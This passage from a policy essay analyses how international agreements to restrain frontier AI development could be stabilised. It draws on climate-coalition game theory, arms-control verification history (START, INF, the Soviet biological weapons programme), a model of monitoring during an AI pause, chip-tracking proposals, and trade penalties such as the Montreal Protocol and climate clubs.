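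This depends on the nine having no interim arrangement. If they could sign for a single year, the tenth country would receive 81.5 before joining, so it would gain by refusing. Harstad lets members choose how long their agreement lasts and finds that even very patient countries form coalitions of at most three. He gets larger coalitions, sometimes of all countries, when an agreement can limit emissions but not specify investment in clean technology. Members then invest less as the next negotiation approaches, because they expect the others to demand deeper cuts from countries with more clean technology. A short agreement therefore hurts everyone, including the country whose refusal led to it. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that small differences in how the negotiations work can change such models' results, and suggest that real negotiations may be just as sensitive.

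In Karp and Sakamoto's model, countries make no long-term commitments, and any member can dissolve the agreement and reopen talks. A large agreement can still last, often after several weak ones have failed, if countries think reaching one is possible but hard. If they thought a second large agreement was almost certain, each would abandon the first in the hope of being an outsider next time. If they thought a large agreement was very unlikely, they would settle for a weak one.

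Carraro and Siniscalco find that payments can also enlarge a coalition, even to all countries, but only with some form of commitment. In the ten-country example, a fourth member needs a payment of 1.5 to make staying worthwhile. The other three could easily pay this, because the fourth member's arrival raises their payoffs by 7.5 in total. But after sharing the bill, each of the three would have 13.5 and could get 15.5 by leaving.

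Most of these models also treat countries as equals, so they measure a coalition by its number of members, regardless of which countries have joined. If three countries cause most of the harm, a coalition of those three may be large enough.

In laboratory experiments, the simplest version of the game gave some support to the pessimistic prediction of low participation. Karp and Simon cite three sets of these experiments from 2009, by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl; Burger and Kolstad; and Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm.

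### When one outsider can cause the whole harm

In all these models, each country's effort adds to the total. Such models do not fit the danger MIRI describes, in which a single reckless AI project makes everyone else's caution worthless. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on whichever country restrains itself least.

Suppose again that restraint costs each of ten countries 2.5, but that each gets a benefit of 10 if all ten restrain and nothing otherwise. If nine are already restraining, the tenth gains 7.5 by joining and nothing by staying out. It joins because it cannot free-ride on a benefit that disappears without it. A coalition of all ten is therefore stable, whereas only three countries joined in the emissions example, even though full cooperation is worth 75 in total in both cases. The nine can also credibly threaten to stop restraining if the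 tenth stays out, because they gain nothing by continuing without it. That threat was hard to make credible among emitters. An emissions treaty can imitate this with a minimum participation clause, but only if the countries that have joined would really give up when one is missing.

The weakest-link problem is a stag hunt with ten hunters, so the difficulty is assuring each country that the others will restrain. A country that restrains loses its 2.5 if any other country does not. It should restrain only if it sees at least a 25% chance that all nine others will. If their decisions are independent, each of the nine must be about 86% likely to restrain. With only one other country, 25% would be enough. As in the two-country game, fear of falling behind a rival would raise these figures.

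A single government that judges the danger differently can also undo the agreement. If it expects to keep the system under control, it may value universal restraint at only 2 and refuse to join because restraint costs 2.5. In an emissions agreement, its refusal would reduce the others' benefit by a tenth. In the weakest-link case, they would lose all of it, so each of the other nine would be willing to pay up to 7.5 to get it to join, or 67.5 altogether. A government that does fear the danger could pretend otherwise to obtain the same payment.

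Frontier AI probably lies between these cases, because one unrestrained project might or might not cause a disaster. Suppose each project has an independent 20% chance of causing one. With ten projects, the chance of at least one disaster is 89%, and stopping a single project lowers it only to 87%. Stopping the last project lowers it from 20% to zero. Each country's restraint therefore becomes more valuable as more countries restrain.

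If a disaster would cost each country 100 and restraint costs 10, a country gains by stopping its project once no more than three others remain. With all ten projects running, no country would stop on its own. But if six agreed to stop, the other four would gain by stopping too, and none of the ten would then gain by restarting. Karp and Simon describe similar results by Heal and Kunreuther, in which every country gains by joining once enough others have joined.

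Limiting frontier AI also requires restraint from fewer countries than cutting emissions does. A country without the chips and engineers to build such systems has little to give up, unless it hosts a project that has moved there from elsewhere. It can still free-ride on inspections that others pay for. Each contribution to inspections makes everyone a little safer, much as each emission cut helps stabilize the climate, so most countries will be tempted to leave the cost to a few.

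## Secret violations, verification and time to respond

A party that cheats in secret misleads the other parties, which an outsider cannot do. The others keep to the agreement because they believe the cheater is keeping to it too.

Barrett's view that a threat that keeps countries from leaving an agreement also keeps them from cheating is plausible for emissions, where a hidden ton saves the polluter no more than a declared one. But in a technology race, a country that cheats secretly can advance while its rival stays paused, until the rival finds out, whereas the rival can resume at once if the country leaves openly. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 in an open race and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival never responds, so neither country would gain by leaving openly, but both would be tempted to cheat.

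### What counts as effective verification

American officials worked out what verification has to achieve while negotiating nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. A 1989 US government paper on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gan cites, divides verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a breach would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had already made a similar distinction between monitoring, which gathers data, and verification, which assesses the data and decides on a response.

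START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Satellites and other intelligence supplied much of the information about compliance. The treaty added data exchanges, twelve types of inspection and exhibition, and continuous monitoring of the plants that assembled mobile missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). Each side also had to broadcast its missile test data unencrypted.

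The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) reports that American intelligence could count deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers with "virtual certainty". But it calls the ability to monitor mobile missiles in storage "questionable". The Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for stored missiles, though he judged that the Soviets had not hidden several hundred or more.

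Whether such a gap matters is a separate judgement. A Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but it would have had no military significance in shooting down American missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the cheating that intelligence analysts considered feasible under START would also have no military significance, but declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee would have preferred them to set that figure before anyone estimated how much cheating was possible.

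According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard tolerates some cheating. The 1987 INF Treaty, for example, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* concedes that the Soviets might hide a few. But they could not test the missiles or train troops to use them without being detected, so the hidden missiles would be of little military use.

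Large arsenals also gave each side time to respond to cheating. A State Department report on New START, a later treaty, argued that Russian cheating would have little effect on America's ability to retaliate, according to The Washington Times (2010). The United States could also respond by loading many more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. The naval treaties between the world wars had no such safeguard. Japan and Germany could build warships well above their permitted tonnage, which the Arms Control Association blames on the lack of reliable verification and the other parties' weak resolve.

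### How much monitoring deters a breach

Early detection of cheating protects the country that is complying. Verification is also meant to build confidence between the parties and to deter cheating by making it less profitable, according to Fetter and Rodionov's *Verifying START*. Gan uses a game to calculate how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating and whether countries would pay for it. Each country's payoffs before it pays for monitoring are as follows.

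| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and full control of the technology a value of 4, which the two countries share equally unless one advances alone. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breach is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that commits it.

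In the game, the leading country first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to comply or to advance in secret. Evidence of a secret programme turns up at random, on average m times a month. If the evidence turns up in time, the other country can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so the threat to restart is credible.

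The time available for this response is the response window, w, after which the breach has become decisive. The chance of catching a cheat within it is

1 − e^(−m × w).

A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it escapes detection (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it (1.0 instead of 2.5), so the expected gain and loss balance when the chance of being caught is 32%. To deter cheating, the monthly rate of findings (m) multiplied by the window in months (w) must therefore be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets the window at 12 months, the time the follower needs at the start of the pause to catch up with the halted leader. Monitoring must then produce at least 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month. At that minimum rate, evidence of a secret programme takes 31 months to appear on average.

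Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so each will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring. Gan sets the price at 27 for each finding a month, so countries will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. An agreement needs only 0.0319, so one is possible. At that rate, monitoring costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

Deterrence works here even though a breach has a 68% chance of success, because a country that cheats would lose about twice as much if caught as it would gain by succeeding. The risk of being caught only has to make cheating no better than complying. But this calculation restrains only a government that sees the payoffs as Gan does, and one that cheats anyway will probably succeed. The Senate committee warned that a country may violate a treaty for reasons that have little to do with rational military planning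 as Americans understand it.

Protecting against breaches costs much more than deterring them. To hold the chance of a successful breach to 10%, the countries would need a rate of 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for. The highest rate they would pay for catches only 49% of breaches within 12 months, which a government that fears permanent defeat would find hard to accept.

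Even adequate monitoring only turns the game into a stag hunt, so the parties still need confidence in each other.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI during the pause, but their stock of chips keeps growing, doubling their computing capacity every six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause is as far behind the leader as it was at the start, but it has more chips, so it catches up sooner. The leader therefore has less time to respond and needs more frequent findings to deter cheating.

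| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Each country's payoff after paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The countries will pay for no more than 0.0556 findings a month, and that rate deters only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The window shrinks to this length at month 18.9, after which adequate monitoring is still possible but costs more than the agreement is worth to them. The visible gap in capability has not changed, so a government watching only that gap would miss the danger. A fixed inspection standard also fails, because the window keeps shrinking. Detecting a breach within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late after a year, when the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

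The date is very sensitive to the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. The limit falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart or computing capacity doubles every three months. An agreement that also froze computing capacity would stop the window from shrinking, but the parties would then have to verify the freeze.

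Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. If that window also shrinks as computing capacity grows, the limit comes at month 12.4. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement even at the start. But if the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can confirm it, cooperation becomes safer and the limit moves to month 25.5.

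Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, and the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. The game assumes that findings are always true and public, that a country cannot stop cheating once it has begun, and that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. The last assumption is doubtful, because in Gan's fuller model an overtaken leader can still be first to reach the most advanced AI.

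The risks of catastrophe in the game are also milder than those in the rest of Gan's model, where an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, restraint is worth so little that the countries stop paying for adequate monitoring almost at once. The window shrinks because computing capacity grows, but month 18.9 is not a forecast.

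### When openness exposes military secrets

Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that openness can also be dangerous, because the information a country must reveal to show that it is complying may help a rival attack it. An inspector who confirms how many missiles a base holds also learns where they are and perhaps how well the base protects them. If no level of openness can prove compliance without making a country easier to attack, the countries will not agree, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

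The security lost by opening facilities could shorten Gan's agreement considerably. Suppose each country loses another 0.5 this way, whether or not anyone cheats. The gain available to fund monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the countries will fund only enough to produce 0.037 findings a month. That rate requires a window of more than ten months, so the agreement would fail just before month 6.

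American negotiators had to weigh the same drawback. According to the CIA's statement on the INF Treaty, only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. But the United States would have had to give Soviet inspectors the same access to American territory, which it considered unacceptable.

In START, two rivals worked around the problem by counting large objects that were hard to hide and accepting weaker checks where inspections would have revealed too much. The United States wanted to monitor factories that made solid rocket motors, which would have helped it find undeclared mobile missiles. The Soviets resisted, and the United States gave way in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. It also accepted little certainty about how many cruise missiles a bomber carried, to avoid intrusive inspections of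 its own aircraft. The treaty left out some weapons, including America's sea-launched cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

The bargain was easier to accept because hostility had faded. The Soviet Union had collapsed by the time the Senate committee reported, and the committee wrote that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the country had still been the united and aggressive power of earlier years. START succeeded, but it still supports Coe and Vaynman's argument because the two sides limited mostly what they could check without giving up too much.

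### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no such system of checks. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, but allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. The Soviet Union joined and, according to the Arms Control Association, was soon violating the convention on a massive scale. It expanded its weapons programme after signing and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines. Its scientists worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

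In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The best evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet weapons programme from the inside. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

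The convention did not require countries to declare their laboratories and created no inspectorate. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union also did not face the threat that deterrence depends on in Gan's game. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not restart the programme when it suspected cheating.

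Inspectors would have had a harder task than under START, because a laboratory that grows anthrax may be making either a vaccine or a weapon, while a missile silo has only one purpose. To tell the difference, inspectors may need to see research records, equipment and samples, which can reveal military or commercial secrets. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to exchange information and visit each other's biological sites. The Senate committee welcomed the agreement but remained concerned that the Russian programme might be continuing. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

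The wider effort to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention ran into the same difficulty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that provided for declarations and visits, arguing that the visits would put national security and business secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. This argument is close to Coe and Vaynman's explanation, but it doesn't explain the original ban. In 1972 Western governments accepted a convention without inspections partly because they saw little military use for biological weapons.

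### What inspectors could check in AI

A large AI data centre is like a missile base in that it is expensive, uses a lot of power and holds equipment that inspectors can count. But it is also like a biological laboratory, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden system, and a visitor cannot tell which by looking at the building.

Proposals for verification start with counting chips. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), governments would find existing chips through company reports, sales records, power consumption, intelligence and informants, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.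 Tracking chips is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is above the proposed limit. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, similarly has inspectors count chips, audit data centres and confine training to audited sites.

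The technology is the weak point in monitoring how chips are used. Scher and colleagues want chips to carry tamper-resistant mechanisms that show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, but these mechanisms still need development. Until they are ready, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

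A chip that could prove compliance without revealing anything else would reduce that drawback. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs are good enough, because their makers did not build them to withstand a hostile government and a rival might suspect a deliberate weakness in them. Physical protection against tampering is the least mature part, because engineers cannot check it as rigorously as software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the protective casings for each other's chips, so that each has a reason to make them hard to defeat.

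They would also test finished chips at random. If inspectors thoroughly test one chip in every thousand, the chance that they test at least one compromised chip is about 10% for a batch of 100 compromised chips, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Like START, this system would be better at detecting large violations than small ones. That is reassuring only if a small violation cannot be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised chip might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model that is already trained.

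Governments would also struggle to decide how much cheating matters. The Joint Chiefs declined to answer this question about missiles, and AI inspectors would face it too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and that amount would fall as better methods produce more capable systems from the same number of calculations. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, although a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to find than a data centre.

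Aarne and Petrie expect that a basic system of hardware checks could expand fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. If Gan is right about the shrinking window, an agreement could start with modest checks, but its members would have to improve them or make them cheaper before the window became too short.

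## Trade penalties for countries that stay outside

A trade penalty is a tariff, charge or ban that parties impose on trade with outsiders. It can protect the parties' producers from competitors that don't bear the cost of restraint, or make outsiders worse off so that they join. Getting outsiders to join usually takes a much larger penalty.

If the parties charge their steelmakers $50 for each ton of carbon dioxide, and making a ton of steel emits two tons, their steelmakers pay $100 per ton of steel that foreign competitors do not. Charging $100 on each ton of imported steel and refunding $100 on each ton exported removes this disadvantage both at home and abroad. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that such a border adjustment can stop leakage but does not stop free-riding. An outsider that exports little steel loses little from the charge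 and still benefits from the parties' cuts.

A penalty meant to bring outsiders in has to outweigh what they gain by staying out. In the example of ten countries whose costs rise with effort, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full coalition, so the penalty must impose a loss of at least that much. If the other nine share the task equally, each must impose a loss of 3.5 through its tariffs. In a coalition of n members, each remaining member must impose a loss of (n − 3)/2 on a country that leaves.

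| Members | Gain from leaving | Loss each other member must impose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 3.5 |

If each member's tariffs cost a country that leaves only 2, the coalition stops growing at seven members. Each member's tariffs may also hurt an outsider less when the coalition is small, because the outsider can sell its goods elsewhere. *Trade Policy as Climate Policy*, a modelling study, finds that tariffs work better as a coalition grows because outsiders have fewer other markets.

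Penalties can also make a country's decision to join depend on how many others have joined. In the simpler example, where restraint costs a country 2.5 and gives every country 1, a country saves 1.5 by staying out. If each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.4, the penalty with three members is only 1.2, so outsiders stay out. With five members it is 2, so every outsider gains by joining and no member gains by leaving. Barrett's 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons* compares this to a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others do.

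### When members would carry out the threat

Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, because their consumers and manufacturers pay more for imports. If the threat of tariffs works, the members never bear that cost. But if a country leaves the coalition of ten anyway, the payoff to each of the other nine falls from 50 to 41.5, so its return would be worth 8.5 a year to each of them. Tariffs that cost each member 2 a year are worthwhile if they bring the country back within a few years. If it never returns, they only add to the loss. An outsider that can withstand the tariffs therefore has reason to wait and see whether the members drop them.

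Harsher penalties tend to be less credible because they cost more to impose. Some would also divide the members. The Kyoto Protocol allowed parties to suspend a country's right to trade emission permits if it exceeded its emission limits. Barrett doubts that the parties would have suspended a large seller, because permit prices would have risen for every country that needed to buy.

Members are more likely to impose a penalty if they benefit from it even when the outsider doesn't give in. Leakage can provide that benefit, because when a restricted industry is moving abroad, blocking its exports wins back sales for the members and protects what the agreement achieves. If the tariffs that cost each member 2 a year also saved it 3 a year in this way, the members would impose them whatever the outsider did. Leakage therefore makes the threat to punish outsiders more believable, even though it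 weakens the agreement.

A credible threat of tariffs can change policy even in the United States. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But the EU was defending its own exporters under rules that both sides had accepted. Punishing a free-rider is harder because every member benefits if the free-rider gives in, so each would prefer the others to bear the cost of the penalties.

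A country that has accepted no rules may deny that others have any right to punish it. Barrett warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement could start a trade war. The penalties must also apply to parties that break the limits, or a country could escape the penalties by joining and then ignoring its obligations.

### The Montreal Protocol

About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which increases deaths from skin cancer. Substitutes were available at modest cost. The companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market for substitutes while closing their market for the old chemicals.

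The protocol limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A party therefore can't meet its obligations by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals. *Article 4*, the United Nations Environment Programme's text of the amended trade rules, required parties to ban imports of the original chemicals from countries outside the protocol starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from outsiders. A country could be exempted without joining if it met the limits and reported its data.

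The negotiators also considered banning products that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them. Experts judged this unworkable, and the parties never adopted it.

Developing countries accepted the same final limits as rich ones but could delay the first cuts by ten years. From 1990 the treaty had a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' costs, and it had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett argues that these payments made the trade ban fair, because without them it would have been hard to justify threatening countries that had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in the late 1990s, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

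Barrett considers the trade ban the main incentive to join and comply. The parties never had to impose it, and he thinks the threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to outsiders. His best example of a country changing course is Russia, which threatened to break its limits in the 1990s. The other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and he reports that this worked.

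But it is hard to judge the effect of a threat that nobody carries out, and countries had other reasons to join. By Barrett's own account, self-interest alone could explain the industrial countries' early cuts. The ban probably mattered more to developing countries that imported the chemicals. The founders included the main producers, so a country that stayed outside risked losing its supply in 1993, while one that joined could keep buying for years and receive money from the fund to switch. Because the ban and the fund both encouraged countries to join, we can't tell from the number of members how much each contributed.

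The negotiators also disagreed about the ban's purpose. The policy researcher Duncan Brack reports that some wanted mainly to maximise participation, while others aimed mainly to stop the industry from moving and saw wider participation as a side effect.

The ban may well have been decisive for countries that hoped to sell to or buy from a market outside the treaty. But it only had to outweigh a modest cost of compliance, and the fund covered much of that cost for the countries least willing to pay it. Montreal is therefore weak evidence that trade penalties could sustain an agreement that requires countries to give up something valuable.

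### Climate clubs

A climate treaty can't easily copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because making almost any product emits carbon. Even identical products from the same country may cause different emissions if their factories use different sources of electricity. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus avoids having to calculate each product's emissions by proposing a penalty on countries rather than products. Members of his club adopt a common carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. He finds that without penalties only coalitions that do very little are stable, but that small penalties can sustain a large coalition that cuts emissions substantially.

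The result depends on the carbon price. Nordhaus presented earlier results in a lecture at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. According to IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), a majority of world regions would join at $25 or $50 a ton, but participation would be only about half as high at $75 to $100. A higher price makes membership more expensive without increasing the tariff's penalty for staying out. If the cost of each further ton cut rises in proportion to the cuts already made, doubling the price quadruples a member's cost, so raising it from $25 to $100 multiplies the cost by 16.

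A club that wants a high carbon price therefore needs a high tariff. Bourany (2024) found that global welfare would be highest with a club of every country except Russia, a carbon tax of $100 a ton and a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods. That tariff is far higher than Nordhaus's small penalties, and imposing it on a major trading partner would cost members much more.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) finds that a club using border taxes to deter free-riding could achieve 33% to 68% of the ideal worldwide cut in emissions, depending on whether it starts with the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or those two and China. Outsiders have more to lose when the founders' market is larger. The study also finds that carbon border taxes achieve little if countries use them only to tax the carbon in imports, because they don't reach the emissions from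 goods that outsiders make for themselves or sell to each other.

No group of countries has adopted Nordhaus's uniform tariff. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has the same name as his proposal but relies on voluntary cooperation.

### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has adopted the milder kind of penalty. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in producing them. The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market. Under the 2023 law, it applies to only 2.5% of these emissions in 2026, because European producers still receive many permits free, and rises to the full amount in 2034 as the free permits are phased out. The law gives European exporters no refund, so it protects European producers only in their home market.

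The EU's carbon border charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A government that taxes its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025, Turkey passed a law to create a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. Both moves are consistent with this incentive, but China had long planned to expand its market, so the charge may have affected only the timing. Russia challenged the charge at the WTO. The charge won't apply in full for years, so these reactions are weak evidence of what countries will do when it costs them more.

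### When a powerful country punishes those that join

Models of climate clubs focus on penalties that members impose on outsiders. A dispute over shipping emissions shows that an opponent of an agreement can also penalize countries that want to join.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, drafted the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships whose fuel exceeded emissions limits. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* says the charges would raise $10–15 billion a year. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* reports that 63 countries voted for the plan in April 2025 and 16 oil-producing states voted against it. The countries still had to adopt it formally in October.

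The United States belongs to the IMO but refused to accept the framework. In August 2025 the US Department of Commerce published the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, in which four members of President Trump's cabinet warned other governments that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it failed to stop the framework. By October the threats included tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions for ships' crews and sanctions on individual officials.

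On 17 October 2025, the countries voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year, according to the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List. The motion would have failed if four of the 57 had voted against it. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some countries that voted for delay had supported the plan in April.

The American threats probably contributed to the delay, but the vote does not show how much. China openly favoured the framework before the meeting and still voted for delay. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, even if the supporters had won, countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the result by objecting in writing. Some governments may have preferred a delay to a victory that might not last. Greece and Cyprus,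 which have large shipping interests, abstained, although most EU countries voted against the delay.

The IMO has not voted on the framework since. It cancelled a vote planned for 4 December 2026 and used the day for further talks, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries still supported the core design. But Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the meeting approved a weaker text as the basis for further negotiation. That text would let companies invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* gives October 2027 as the new date for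 adoption, and any carbon price would start in 2029 at the earliest.

The ten-country example shows how retaliation can break up a coalition. Suppose nine countries cooperate and each one's tariffs cost an outsider 3.5. A member that left would gain 24 but lose 28 to the other eight's tariffs, so it stays. Now suppose the tenth country refuses to join and retaliates against every member. If this costs each member more than 4, one of them leaves. If it costs each more than 10, no coalition of any size is stable, even though the members' own tariffs would have been enough to keep the agreement together without the retaliation.

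An opponent also has an advantage before an agreement begins, because it can threaten governments one at a time while no coalition exists to protect them or retaliate. If enough governments give in, the opponent never faces consequences for its threats. The Montreal Protocol's founders did not face this problem with the United States, which signed in 1987.

### Penalties for unrestrained AI

Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border, but an AI developer can sell its services over the internet, and anyone with a copy of a model can run it on suitable chips. A tariff on AI imports would therefore miss much of the trade. Governments could more effectively forbid their companies to buy paid services from developers in countries outside the agreement, because large customers sign contracts and leave payment records. Models that developers give away are much harder to block, because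 a company that has downloaded one can use it without making payments or sending more data across the border.

A ban on buying outsiders' AI would protect the parties' developers from the undercutting that MIRI warns of, so those developers would lobby for it. Other companies would lobby against it because they would have to use weaker systems than their foreign competitors. Users of CFCs could switch to substitutes at a modest cost, but companies limited to restricted AI would fall further behind for as long as outsiders kept advancing, which would make the ban more expensive to maintain every year.

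Whether a trade penalty makes outsiders join depends on what they want from the technology. In the two-country race, where advancing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3, a penalty of just over 1 is enough. If a government expects military dominance and values advancing alone at 40, the penalty would have to exceed 37, and lost sales of AI services are unlikely to matter that much to it.

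In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader penalty. An International AI Organization, modelled partly on the International Maritime Organization, would certify countries, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries.

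Certifying whole countries saves inspectors from judging every AI system sold abroad. It also partly answers the question of who would impose the penalties. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification might require a country to apply the trade restrictions itself, so a member that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing access to the other members' markets. The other members would still have to be willing to punish it, which is doubtful if it is a large trading partner.

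The import ban has the same problem as the Montreal rule that the parties abandoned. A customs officer can't tell from a machine part whether an engineer used AI to design it. As companies adopt AI for ordinary work, the ban could also cover nearly everything an uncertified country exports. It would then be far harsher than Nordhaus's tariff, and governments would hesitate to impose it on a country that supplies much of their countries' imports.

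A uniform tariff on ordinary goods would avoid both the tracing and the copying, because the penalty need not fall on AI. It could deter a small trading country from hosting a project that had moved there to escape the limits. That country would gain far less from the project than from access to the members' markets, and it would have little power to retaliate. A tariff is least likely to work against the United States and China, whose restraint matters most, because they have much more to gain from advancing and could hurt the members in return.

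## Controlling supplies and sharing benefits

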